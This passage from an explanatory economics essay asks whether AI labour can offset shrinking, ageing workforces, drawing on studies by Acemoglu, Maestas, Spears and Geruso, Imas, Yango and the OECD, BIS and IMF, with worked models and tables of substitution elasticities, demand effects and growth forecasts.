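Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced the US result exactly and then changed the method. The original analysis lets growth vary with each state's starting mix of industries. Without that adjustment, the 5.5% loss shrinks to 0.3%. Keeping the adjustment but leaving out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC gives a loss of 3.5%, which is no longer statistically significant. Maestas and colleagues had tried leaving out one state at a time, which made little difference.

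Adjusting for industry is reasonable, because a state with many steelworks in 1980 was likely to grow slowly whatever its age structure. But the adjustment adds 42 control variables to a dataset of 153 observations, and a result that depends so heavily on them is fragile. The rival result is also somewhat fragile, since adjusting for industry removed more than a third of the basic wage effect in commuting zones. Neither study's estimate is precise enough for planning a pension system.

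Even if both estimates are sound, they measure different things. The study of birth rates follows a small generation as it enters work, and the number of older people hardly changes for about 50 years. The study of states follows a large generation as it reaches 60. An economy could gain from automation when young workers are scarce and still lose output when experienced workers retire. Many countries, including South Korea, now face both at once.

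The two studies also cover different lengths of time, ten years for Maestas and colleagues and 25 to 60 for Acemoglu and colleagues. Firms need time to redesign factories and offices, so a loss in the first decade could come before a gain in the third. Consistent with this, when Acemoglu and colleagues added the predicted ageing measure to their 30-year comparison of commuting zones, faster ageing went with faster wage growth. But their estimates by year show no early loss before the gain, so timing alone cannot explain the disagreement.

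Adaptation may also depend on interest rates. Maestas and colleagues cite a reply by Gauti Eggertsson and others to Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 result, which covered 169 countries. As a population ages, people save more, interest rates fall and firms borrow to invest in machines. Eggertsson and colleagues found that the link between ageing and growth turned negative between 2008 and 2015, when interest rates in many rich countries were already too low to fall much further.

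### From past declines to coming ones

China's working-age population may fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. With a labour share of 60% and no change in capital, a 70% fall in the workforce would cut GDP by about half. To offset this, technology would have to add about 72 log points to output, seven and a half times the 9.6 needed in the historical comparison. China would have longer to adjust, and it already leads the world in developing and adopting robots, but the data don't show that the response grows in proportion to the shortage.

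Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist whom Smith quotes, makes the same point about fertility. After a century, a population keeps about 40% of its size at 1.56 children per woman, but about 3.5% at 0.75. South Korea's rate is 0.80, and no country in the 1950 data had a rate nearly that low.

Fumio Hayashi reported in 2025 that in countries with long lives and low fertility, ageing is already associated with slower growth. Acemoglu and colleagues found that this result disappears when they compare growth with the *change* in a country's age structure instead of its average level. Their own effect also holds in this group of countries, at about 21 log points, but with a margin of error almost as large. These findings are somewhat reassuring about moderately low fertility, but they do not settle what happens at South Korea's level, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their evidence does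 not cover declines as fast as China's.

A shrinking population also has fewer customers. Smith argues that a firm buys robots only if it expects to sell what they make, and he cites earlier work by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn in which drug companies developed more new medicines for growing markets. Carmakers and other exporters can sell abroad when their home market shrinks, but hairdressers and local bus companies cannot. If the populations of most countries shrink at the same time, exporters will run short of buyers too.

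AI fits the historical pattern only in part. In the past, a shortage of young workers encouraged firms to develop machines for the work that young people did, much of it manual. AI companies are building systems for a world market, and would be doing so even if Japan's birth rate had never fallen. The evidence on scarcity is therefore little help in predicting how quickly AI will improve, but more help in predicting who will use it first. Employers in Japan and South Korea have a stronger reason than most to use AI agents, provided that the agents can do the jobs that are short of workers.

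Automation's effect on wages also depends on what prompts it. Smith points out that Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced wages, while the 2026 study links automation to higher wages. The two findings are compatible if a scarcity of workers prompts the automation. In the model, automation lowers the value of an extra young worker, but wages hold up because there are fewer young workers. If AI advances for reasons unrelated to scarcity, these effects may not balance. If AI took over work much faster than the workforce shrank, output could rise while young workers' wages fell, even in a country short of young people.

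## The view that people do more than AI agents can replace

The substitution argument and the adaptation view are both about whether machines can do the work that a larger population would have done. Critics object that people are also customers, parents, neighbours and citizens. An AI agent that does the paperwork for an unfilled nursing job does not also raise children, ride the local bus or vote, as a nurse might.

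The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso give one of the fullest versions of this objection in *After the Spike* (2025), arguing that a world population that eventually levels off would be better than one that keeps shrinking. They do not name an ideal size or claim an immediate crisis, because they are looking centuries ahead. Spears says in Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025) that the population might fall to about 2 billion over 300 years if the world's birth rate settled at the current US level of about 1.6 children for every two adults.

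### Sharing fixed costs

Part of their case rests on fixed costs, which a business or public service has to pay however many people use it:

cost per user = fixed cost ÷ number of users + extra cost of serving each user

Other people compete with us for goods and services, but they also help pay the fixed costs of providing them. Suppose a specialist cancer unit costs $10 million a year to keep open, plus $5,000 for each patient. With 1,000 patients, the cost is $15,000 each. With 700, it is about $19,300. If insurers will pay no more than $18,000, the unit closes and the 700 lose their treatment. Spears's mother, who had a rare cancer, had to travel to a bigger city for care because her own area had too few similar patients to support a specialist. A town also needs enough customers to support a direct flight or an unusual restaurant.

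In an essay for the Briefing Book, Geruso and Spears cite Acemoglu and Linn's finding that a 1% larger market brought 4% more new drugs for that market. The finding is based on shifts in demand between age groups, so some companies may have moved their research from one group's medicines to another's. If the whole market shrank, the number of new drugs might fall by less than this ratio implies.

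American schools provide more direct evidence about decline. In a chapter of *Demographic Headwinds* (edited by Kearney and Pardue, 2026), Jeffrey Clemens compared school districts that were losing pupils with districts that were gaining them. When enrolment fell by 10%, the cost per pupil rose four times as much as it fell when enrolment grew by 10%. The estimate is preliminary but plausible, because a school can put extra pupils in half-empty classrooms but cannot easily close a tenth of a building.

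AI could reduce some fixed costs. If it halved the cancer unit's fixed cost to $5 million, treating 700 patients would cost about $12,100 each, less than the cost per patient when the unit treated 1,000. AI helps most where the fixed cost is mostly office or analytical work. It helps much less with a railway line, or with a clinical trial that cannot find enough people with the disease. Higher incomes can also help, since 70 customers who each spend 43% more bring a business as much revenue as 100 did before.

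*Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy*, a post from the economics podcast Macro Musings, describes AI agents as a form of "digital pronatalism" because they could produce the ideas that missing people would have had. But the post also points out that inventors need buyers. More AI agents would not make up for the missing buyers unless they made the remaining people richer.

### What Spears and Geruso say about AI

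Spears and Geruso doubt that AI will change the path of the world's population in any simple or automatic way. AI that fills jobs does not by itself raise the birth rate, so the next generation would still be smaller. AI could even lower the birth rate. Spears suggests that people have fewer children partly because the other things they could do with their lives have improved, and AI might improve them further. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, gives the related explanation that modern life makes it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third. AI that took over housework or childcare might instead raise the birth rate.

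When Pethokoukis, who hosts the podcast Faster, Please!, asked Spears about AI, Spears replied that many past technologies made workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that if AI does the same, "it's all the bigger loss to have fewer people". This is true of total output, because if AI doubles what each person produces, the economy loses twice as much output for each missing person. A large population with AI could therefore achieve more than a small one with AI, but the people in the small one would not necessarily be worse off than people today, since they would also be twice as productive. If AI replaces workers instead, an extra worker adds less, and this part of the case for a larger population weakens.

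Spears and Geruso also believe that a good life has value in itself, so a world with more good lives is better, other things equal. On this view, AI labour cannot make up for there being fewer good lives. Someone who cares only about how well people live, and not how many there are, can reject this claim and still accept the argument about fixed costs.

Neighbours and citizens also support things that no employer pays for. Geruso and Spears mention donors to public radio and voters who back public research. AI agents could do a station's accounts or a laboratory's analysis, but they would not replace the donors or the voters. Citizens' work gives them some political leverage, which they might lose if governments no longer depended on that work.

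### Who would buy what the machines make?

Another objection is that machines produce goods but do not buy them. The writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford have argued that mass automation could shrink the economy, because people who lose their wages stop spending. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas works out what would have to be true for this to happen.

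Imas begins with an imaginary island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines take over the fishing, the workers move to coconuts, fish become cheaper and output rises. If machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income and buy nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day in total, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle.

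In the simplest version of Imas's model, firms produce only what people will buy. People spend a baseline amount whatever their income, plus a share of each dollar they earn:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the average share of each extra dollar that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60% of national income, *m* is 0.62, and baseline spending of 38 gives an output of 100. Imas then supposes that AI cuts prices by 30% and reduces workers' share of national income to 5%. People already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Because most income now goes to owners, *m* falls to 0.235, and output falls to about 52.

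The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. Rearranging the equation gives the labour share below which output shrinks:

| Baseline spending after automation | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 57 (up by half) | 33% |
| 76 (doubled) | 6% |

Imas doubts that output would shrink, partly because the labour share might have to fall a long way first. It would have to fall that far only in the lower rows of the table. In Imas's own example, a fall of just over three percentage points would be enough to shrink output.

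The standard reply is that owners spend some of their income and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment in things such as houses, power stations and laboratories. Normally, interest rates fall until firms want to borrow all that people want to save. When Imas adds investment to the model, investment has to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough for that to happen, output drops to about 37.

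Governments could also redistribute the income. Imas suggests a public investment fund that, like Alaska's, pays dividends to every citizen. People could not sell their shares in it. In the example, if workers spent dividends as readily as wages, the fund would have to pay them about 52% of national income to keep output at 100. That is far more than Alaska's fund pays. The fund could be smaller if owners invested more or found new things to buy.

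An economy can also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers young people's wages, so they save less and the economy has less money to invest. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. A government facing this problem would want to give money to people who save it, whereas if demand were weak it would want to give money to people who spend it.

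The demand objection is right if too little of the owners' income reaches people or firms that will spend it. This would happen if wages collapse quickly, owners want little more than they have, interest rates cannot fall enough to turn their savings into investment, and governments do not redistribute the income. Imas thinks these conditions are unlikely to occur together, and expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it.

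The objection is weaker in an ageing country. Baker (2026) notes in *It’s Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!* that some commentators fear running out of jobs while others fear running out of workers. A country can have both problems in different occupations, but wages are unlikely to collapse across the economy while workers are scarce overall. If AI agents only replace people who were never born, as Kelly proposes, nobody loses a wage. Each remaining person would have to buy more to keep total output steady, but in the 30-year example of a shrinking population, purchases per person would only have to grow by about 0.5% a year, more slowly than GDP per person grew in OECD countries before the pandemic.

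### Later retirement, participation, immigration and births

Governments have other ways to respond to a shortage of workers. The figures below come from different countries and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| | Possible gain | Time needed | Relation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later retirement | UK GDP 4% higher, once | Several years | Complements it if older workers learn to use it |
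| Higher participation | 5% more workers, once, if the rate rises from 62% to 65% | Several years | Could compete for part-time office jobs |
| Immigration | 0.3% of the US population a year at 1.2 million arrivals, net of departures | Often months | Competes in some office work, complements in hands-on care |
| Support for births | 5 to 10 million more people in France over 80 years | At least 20 years | Too slow to compete with AI today |

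*4 ways to retain older workers and boost the global economy* (Kantaria, 2026) cites the British estimate from the economist Andrew Scott, which assumes that the UK halves the fall in employment between the ages of 50 and 65. Kantaria calls the gain a 4% annual boost, but it is best understood as a one-time rise in GDP, because people can postpone retirement only so far. If a shrinking workforce takes 0.6 to 1 percentage point a year off growth, the gain would offset about four to seven years of that loss.

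Older workers could produce more with AI, but 45% of baby boomers do not use it at work, according to survey data reported by Kantaria. About 27% want training, while only 17% say they have access to learning opportunities. Later retirement can also hold back younger colleagues. In another chapter of the volume edited by Kearney and Pardue, Nicola Bianchi and Matteo Paradisi report that in the mid-1970s US workers over 50 were about 5 percentage points more likely than those under 30 to hold highly paid management jobs. By 2024 the gap was almost 8.3 points.

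Raising participation means bringing more people who are neither working nor looking for work into the labour force. In *The U.S.-Born labor force will shrink over the next decade*, Bivens reviews the research and concludes that even the most ambitious policies would not materially change US labour force trends. The population is ageing too fast for such policies to offset: people over 65 made up 17.9% of the US population in 2024 and will make up 21.2% by 2035. The increase from 62% to 65% in the table is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. Japan had more success in raising participation, but it had many women and older people to bring into work.

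Bivens argues that only more immigration can keep US GDP growing near its historical pace. This assumes that productivity growth will not speed up, which supporters of AI reject. Karp's case against large-scale immigration leaves out that immigrants, unlike AI agents, are also customers and neighbours.

However, the number of immigrants required can be large. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 fell by an average of about 455,000 a year between 1995 and 2024, even with immigration. Keeping it steady would have taken that many additional working-age immigrants every year. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of foreign residents of all ages in Japan rose by about 218,000 a year. Immigration also moves people between countries without adding to the world's population, so it cannot prevent the global decline that concerns Spears and Geruso.

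More births would address that decline, but very slowly, and until they grow up, the extra children would add to the number of people workers support. Money alone seems to have little effect on birth rates. Geruso told Oppenheimer (2025), in *Making the Case for People*, that Sweden, Denmark and Finland have lower birth rates than the United States despite free or heavily subsidised services for families. In Clearer Thinking's interview, Spears said that lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 per woman in 26 countries, and none has returned to two.

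The demographer Lyman Stone is more optimistic. The gain he estimates for France, shown in the table, equals roughly 7% to 15% of the country's present population. This is compatible with the record that Spears describes, because a policy can add millions of people without bringing the birth rate back to two children per woman. Those extra people may or may not be needed as workers, depending on what AI can do by the time they grow up, but they would still be customers, neighbours and citizens.

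## How much output AI labour can add

How much AI agents can add to a country's output depends on how well their work can take the place of people's. Economists describe this with a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs that go into it. A simple one is:

output = *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

*K* is physical capital, such as buildings and machines. *L* is effective labour, the combined work of people and AI. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of physical capital, about a third. Doubling effective labour raises output by about 59% if physical capital stays the same. Output doubles only if physical capital doubles too.

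### Perfect substitutes and bottlenecks

If AI and people are perfect substitutes, their work simply adds up:

*L* = *H* + φ*A*

Here *H* is the number of human workers, *A* is the number of units of AI, and φ is the amount of human work that one unit does. If 26 out of 100 workers retire and each unit of AI does half a worker's job, 52 units replace the lost work. Enough AI can offset any fall in *H*, even to zero.

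AI and people are complements when each needs the other's work. AI agents might design ten buildings in an afternoon, but only one will go up if there are bricklayers for one site. Effective labour then behaves like an average in which the scarcer input counts most. With equal starting shares and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it is:

*L* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*H* + 0.5/*A*)

An elasticity of 0.5 means that when AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human labour, firms raise the ratio of AI to people by only about 5%. Suppose *H* and *A* both start at 1, so effective labour is also 1. The table shows what happens as AI grows, first with the original workforce and then with one 26% smaller, as in the earlier 30-year example.

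| Units of AI | Effective labour, original workforce | Effective labour, workforce 26% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.48 |

Doubling the amount of AI more than makes up for the missing workers. But effective labour can never exceed 2*H*, so the ceiling falls as the workforce shrinks. A workforce that shrinks by 1% a year halves in about 69 years, and after that no amount of AI can bring effective labour back to its starting level. If China's workforce fell by 70%, as its working-age population may by 2100, the ceiling would be 60% of the starting level. Effective labour per worker could still double, so people might be better off in a smaller economy.

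The next table shows how much AI would have to grow to keep effective labour constant, again with equal starting shares.

| Fall in the human workforce | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 30% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | No amount is enough |
| 70% | 70% | 111% | No amount is enough |

There is a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1, and none when it is above 1.

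Each 0.5 in the formula is the share of labour income that goes to AI or to people at the start, and equal shares exaggerate AI's present role. If AI's share is *b*, the ceiling on effective labour at an elasticity of 0.5 is *H*/(1 − *b*). Unlimited AI would therefore raise effective labour by only about 5% if AI's share were 5%, but could raise it tenfold if the share were 90%.

This weakens the argument that AI labour matters because companies can copy it. More computing power increases *A*, but if AI and people are complements, extra copies of the same agent soon add very little output. The ceiling on output rises only if AI learns to do the kinds of work that are limiting production, which in this formula means a larger *b*.

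### What more AI does to wages

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) puts a similar production function into a model of a whole economy, where people work when young and live off their savings when old. They choose how many children to have, and each child takes time away from paid work. Their savings pay for both physical capital and AI capital, so building more of one can leave less for the other.

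More AI capital affects wages in two ways. It raises output per worker, which makes firms want more workers, and it takes over part of the work, which reduces workers' share of income. If physical capital and hours worked stay the same, the net effect is:

change in wages (%) ≈ *b* × (1 − α − ρ) × change in AI capital (%)

Here ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and people. Yango sets α at 0.33 and σ at 2, which gives AI a share *b* of 20.6%. The table shows the effects of 10% more AI capital. The row for an elasticity of 2 is Yango's own, and the other rows apply the same formula with α and *b* unchanged.

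| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wages | Labour share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +3.4% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +1.4% | +1.4% | No change |
| 2 | +1.4% | +0.35% | −1.0% |
| About 3 | +1.4% | No change | −1.4% |
| 5 | +1.4% | −0.3% | −1.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | +1.4% | −0.7% | −2.1% |

At an elasticity of 2, output grows and workers earn more, but their share of output shrinks. Wages fall only when the elasticity is above 1/α, or about 3.

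The elasticity therefore determines both whether AI can replace a shrinking workforce and what happens to the wages of the workers who remain. Below 1, more AI raises wages strongly, but human labour limits total output. Above about 3, AI can make up for any loss of workers, but adding it lowers wages. Andreessen predicts that AI will replace the missing workers and that the remaining ones will be "at a premium". In this model, more AI can both replace the missing workers and raise wages only if the elasticity is between 1 and about 3. Wages could be higher than the table shows if firms also added physical capital, or if the workforce shrank at the same time.

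Yango calls an elasticity of 2 conservative, because most estimates for capital and labour in general are between 0.4 and 0.7, and even the high ones are only about 1.3. It is conservative about wages, but it favours the substitution argument, since the ceiling applies at 0.5. Those estimates are also a weak guide to AI agents. A delivery van still needs a driver, whereas an agent that can do an accountant's whole job is much closer to a perfect substitute for the accountant.

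### AI, saving and birth rates

Yango's main finding is that better AI raises the return on savings, because firms want more capital, while longer lives lower it, because people save more for retirement. Eggertsson and colleagues argued that ageing countries may automate partly because interest rates are low. An AI boom that raises rates would weaken that effect, although older countries' savings would help to pay for the boom.

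AI and longer lives also have opposite effects on birth rates. AI raises incomes, so people have slightly more children, while people who expect a longer retirement work and save more and have fewer children. In Yango's simulations, a small, temporary improvement in AI raises output by about 0.11% at first and barely changes fertility, while a rise in life expectancy lowers fertility by about 0.2%. The model omits Spears's suggestion that people have fewer children because the alternatives have improved, so it leaves open whether AI would lower births further.

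The simulated economy is also little like Japan or South Korea. Its workforce doubles every generation, because each household has two children and each child forms a household. The model also combines generation-long periods with discount and depreciation rates that economists normally use for a single year. These assumptions make the size and timing of the simulated effects hard to apply to a real country. The wage thresholds don't have this problem, because they follow from the production function alone.

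### Ageing Asian economies

*Harnessing the Synergy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Capital Restructuring* (Lee and McKibbin, 2026) collects studies of six Asian economies for SEACEN, a research centre of Asian central banks. Several use G-Cubed, a model that links many countries and industries. The Korean study represents AI as faster growth in total factor productivity, as a larger share of income for capital, and as a change in how productive workers are at different ages. It also simulates AI gains in the United States separately from gains in South Korea. The Malaysian study simulates ageing alone, AI alone, both together, and a case in which Malaysia adopts AI late.

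Lee and McKibbin conclude that ageing does not by itself lower living standards, and that countries that invest in skills and spread AI widely can "substantially cushion" its effect on growth. This is a weaker claim than saying they can offset it. Simulations like theirs assume a gain from AI and work out its effects, so they can't show that the gain will be large enough to offset ageing.

The fastest-ageing countries are not always the best prepared to use AI. The table combines Lee and McKibbin's population figures with countries' positions on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index.

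| | Aged 65 and over, 2023 | Aged 65 and over, 2050 | AI preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 18.3% | 39.7% | Above the advanced-economy average |
| Japan | 29.6% | 37.5% | Above the advanced-economy average |
| Singapore | 13.1% | 26.8% | Highest in the world |
| China | 14.3% | 30.9% | Between the advanced and emerging averages |
| Thailand | 14.7% | 29.6% | Between the advanced and emerging averages |
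| Sri Lanka | 11.7% | 20.3% | Below the emerging-economy average |

A country that adopts AI late could grow more slowly at first, as well as waiting longer for the benefits. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find in an IMF model that well-prepared economies adopt AI first and grow faster immediately. Emerging economies adopt it later, and their growth suffers at first because capital becomes more expensive. AI could therefore raise borrowing costs for an ageing country such as Thailand before it adds much labour there.

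Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. They find that better preparation and access to technology would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

### AI's contribution and the cost of ageing

Forecasts of AI's contribution range from almost nothing to about one percentage point of growth a year. *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026), a study of US government debt for the German development bank KfW, collects several of the lower forecasts. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), gives the median of a wider group. The OECD's figure comes from an article that Коваленко (2026) summarises in *ОЕСР*.

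Some estimates are for growth in total factor productivity and others are for growth in output or income, so they can't be compared directly. When productivity rises, firms have reason to add capital, so output eventually rises by more than productivity. If capital grows in line with output and the labour share is 60%, we can convert a productivity figure to an output figure by dividing it by 0.6. All the figures in the table are percentage points a year.

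| Estimate of AI's contribution | As published | As growth in output or income |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.06 (productivity) | 0.1 |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2026 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dallas Fed, 2025 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, from 2027 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Median in the BIS study | 0.5 (productivity) | 0.8 |
| IMF, for Asia | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| OECD | Up to 1 | Up to 1 |

Acemoglu's estimate and the budget office's are almost identical when expressed in the same unit, although Bales classes the first as pessimistic and the second as moderate. The budget office expects AI to make US GDP 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be. Its growth projections already include that gain, so adding it to them would count it twice.

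The next table sets these figures against estimates of what ageing costs.

| | Ageing takes away each year | AI adds each year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 points (1980–2010) | 0.1 to 0.3 points |
| Asia as a whole | 0.3 points by 2050 | 0.2 to 1 point |
| OECD countries most affected | Up to 0.8 points | Up to 1 point |
| South Korea | 0.7 to 1.2 points | Up to 1 point |

The American figure for ageing comes from Maestas and colleagues and may be too high. The Korean range comes from the earlier rough calculation for the fastest-ageing countries. Srinivasan estimates that AI could add up to 1 percentage point a year to growth in Asian economies with skilled workers and strong institutions, compared with a future without AI, and says it can offset the drag from shrinking workforces in Japan and South Korea. On these figures, the largest expected gain would cover South Korea's loss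 if its firms kept their existing capital, but not if capital shrank along with the workforce.

Later retirement would reduce the amount of lost labour AI would need to replace, but the OECD paper *Enhancing productivity and growth in an ageing society* finds that longer working lives could not fully offset ageing's effect on employment.

AI's gains may not last as long as the losses from ageing, even where they are larger each year. The OECD's estimate for AI covers ten years, while its estimate for ageing covers several decades. Suppose AI adds 1 percentage point to annual growth in income per person for ten years and nothing after that, while ageing subtracts 0.8 points throughout. AI's total gain would offset about 12 years of ageing. After 30 years, income per person would be about 13% lower than it would have been with neither AI nor ageing. AI would have to keep improving or spreading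 to new kinds of work to offset ageing for as long as it lasts.

The OECD considers it unclear whether even a significant revival in productivity growth would on its own make up for the decline in labour.

### Why the estimates differ

Many of these forecasts build up from individual tasks:

productivity gain ≈ share of work AI can do × share of that work where firms use it × average cost saving

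The OECD uses a method of this kind for the G7 economies. It combines measured gains in particular activities with evidence on how much work AI could affect and how quickly firms are likely to adopt it. It then reports the result for three scenarios. The invented examples below show how small differences in each assumption multiply.

| | Work AI can do | Work where firms use it | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
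|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% | 15% | 0.6% | 0.06 points |
| Middle | 40% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| High | 60% | 70% | 25% | 10.5% | 1 point |

These assumptions reproduce almost the whole range of published forecasts. The gain in the high example is more than 17 times the gain in the low one, although no single assumption is more than three and a half times as large.

Older forecasts assumed AI would be less capable than it now is. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years drew on evidence about tools that mostly answered one request at a time. The strongest AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI can therefore do a larger share of work than Acemoglu could reasonably have assumed, and it can save more when it completes a whole task instead of helping with one step. His estimate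 is now best treated as a record of what AI seemed able to do in 2024.

The assumptions about adoption have held up better. More capable agents don't by themselves make firms reorganise their work around them, and software alone still can't lay bricks or wash patients. Forecasts that underestimated AI's capabilities could still turn out roughly right for the next few years if firms are slow to use them.

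Productivity gains in particular tasks may also fail to add up across an economy. If AI halves the time a law firm takes to draft a contract, clients gain little if the delay is in negotiating it. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that the economy-wide effect depends on workers and capital moving between firms, which takes time. A country gains the full benefit of AI only if displaced workers move into jobs that need them, and some may not find new jobs quickly. Between late 2023 and late 2025, US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed.

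The task method works only for small changes in an economy that otherwise stays much the same. It can't model AI labour growing like a population, and it generally leaves out AI's effect on research. If AI could do nearly all kinds of work, growth would depend on how fast companies could build chips and power stations, and a forecast of one percentage point a year could be far too low.

### What productivity data show so far

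According to Bales, US labour productivity grew by about 2.3% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.4% before generative AI. The extra growth of roughly 0.85 points a year is as large as the more optimistic forecasts for AI, but AI is unlikely to explain all of it. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. If adopters were similar in size to other firms, their productivity would have had to grow nearly five points a year faster to explain the whole increase. Some firms may have managed that, but it is hard to believe that adopters did so on average. Bales leaves open whether the cause is AI or the business cycle, and cites a 2026 study by Baslandze and colleagues which found that the benefits of firms' AI investments did not yet appear in aggregate productivity data.

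The data are also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI labour simply adds to human labour. Korinek and McKelvey, whom Yango cites, estimate that quality-adjusted AI output in the United States grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, or at least 21-fold each year. If AI had begun as 0.1% of effective labour and were a perfect substitute for people, two years of such growth would have raised effective labour by about 44%, but measured productivity rose by less than 5%.

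One explanation is that a 21-fold increase in quality-adjusted AI output does not mean 21 times as much useful work. An AI model that scores far higher on difficult mathematics may be no better at handling an insurance claim. Human work may also be the bottleneck, as in the economic model with an elasticity of 0.5, or firms may not yet have reorganised to use the extra output. Ageing countries could see a large gain later if firms reorganise, but a lasting bottleneck would keep total output tied to the number of workers.

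Countries that were better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster growth in labour productivity over the next two years, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. They also had faster growth in business investment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the work AI does from the effect of firms' spending on building it. Spending on data centres has reached about 0.8% of US GDP and raises output now, even if the AI that runs in them never replaces retired workers.

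South Korea's income has grown by more than the volume of its production because AI demand has raised the price of the semiconductors it exports. Five firms earned 43% of its export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. The extra income is already helping the country pay for an older population, but it could fall if AI investment slowed, and it is not evidence that AI agents can do Korean workers' jobs.

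### How fast organisations can change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that how quickly AI affects the economy depends more on how fast people and organisations can change than on what AI can do. They compare AI to earlier transformative technologies such as electricity. On this view, even an AI agent that can prove theorems may take years to change how a hospital works, because the hospital has to redesign jobs and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

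Earlier technologies give this argument some support. In the history that Bales presents, each took decades to have its full effect on productivity.

| Technology | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, patented 1769 | Less than 0.01 points a year added to British productivity growth, 1760–1800 | 0.2 to 0.3 points a year, 1830–1850 |
| Electricity, on the market by 1890 | US factory productivity growth below 1% a year, 1890–1910 | Above 5% a year in the 1920s |
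| Computers | US productivity growth fell from 2.87% to 1.35% a year, 1973–1995 | 2.67% a year, 1995–2000 |

Electricity brought large gains only when factories replaced central power systems with separate motors and assembly lines. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Firms first spend time and money on new equipment, training and procedures, so measured productivity may fall before it rises. The Dallas Fed, which Bales cites, argues that productivity booms often become visible only about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of all firms have fully adopted the technology. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, that would be 2042, but South Korea expects to have 50 older people for every 100 of working age by 2036.

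AI could spread faster, because it runs on computers and networks that firms already own. Generative AI reached most users within three years, faster than personal computers or the internet did, according to figures cited by Yango. An employee can start using a chatbot in a day, but a firm that hands a whole process to AI agents has to change its records, rules and staffing. The agents may speed up that work by rewriting old software or drafting new procedures, though they can't so easily shorten negotiations with a union or a regulator.

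An ageing population could make AI adoption faster or slower. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries adopted robots sooner, and young workers' jobs may again be the easiest to automate. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, an OECD working paper based on a survey of adults' skills, finds that exposure to automation by AI declines rapidly with age, because experience tends to complement AI. This is encouraging for countries short of young people. But according to the paper, benefiting from AI requires workers to retrain and change jobs, and new firms to replace old ones, which may happen less in an older society.

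The income lost to slow adoption depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose ageing reduces a country's growth in income per person by 0.8 points a year and AI adds 1 point a year for ten years. If AI's contribution starts immediately, income after ten years is about 2% higher than it would be with neither ageing nor AI. If it starts ten years late, income is about 8% below that baseline after ten years. After 20 years, income is about 6% below the baseline in both cases. The delay lowers income only temporarily in this example, but people who retire during those ten years would have to rely on a smaller economy.

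## Whether AI can do the jobs that ageing leaves unfilled

Even if AI replaced as much labour as an ageing country loses, hospitals and farms could still be short of staff, because AI can fill a vacancy only if it can do that particular job. Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that AI and robots could offset the economic effects of an ageing workforce, but that this depends on which industries are ageing. AI and robots can most easily replace workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Agriculture and health employ many people and have older workforces, but less of their work can be automated.

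An invented economy with 1,000 jobs shows why this matters.

| | Offices and finance | Health, care and farming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Jobs left unfilled by retirement | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Share of the work AI can do | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Jobs' worth of work AI does | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| Surplus or shortage of workers | 160 too many | 40 too few | 120 too many |

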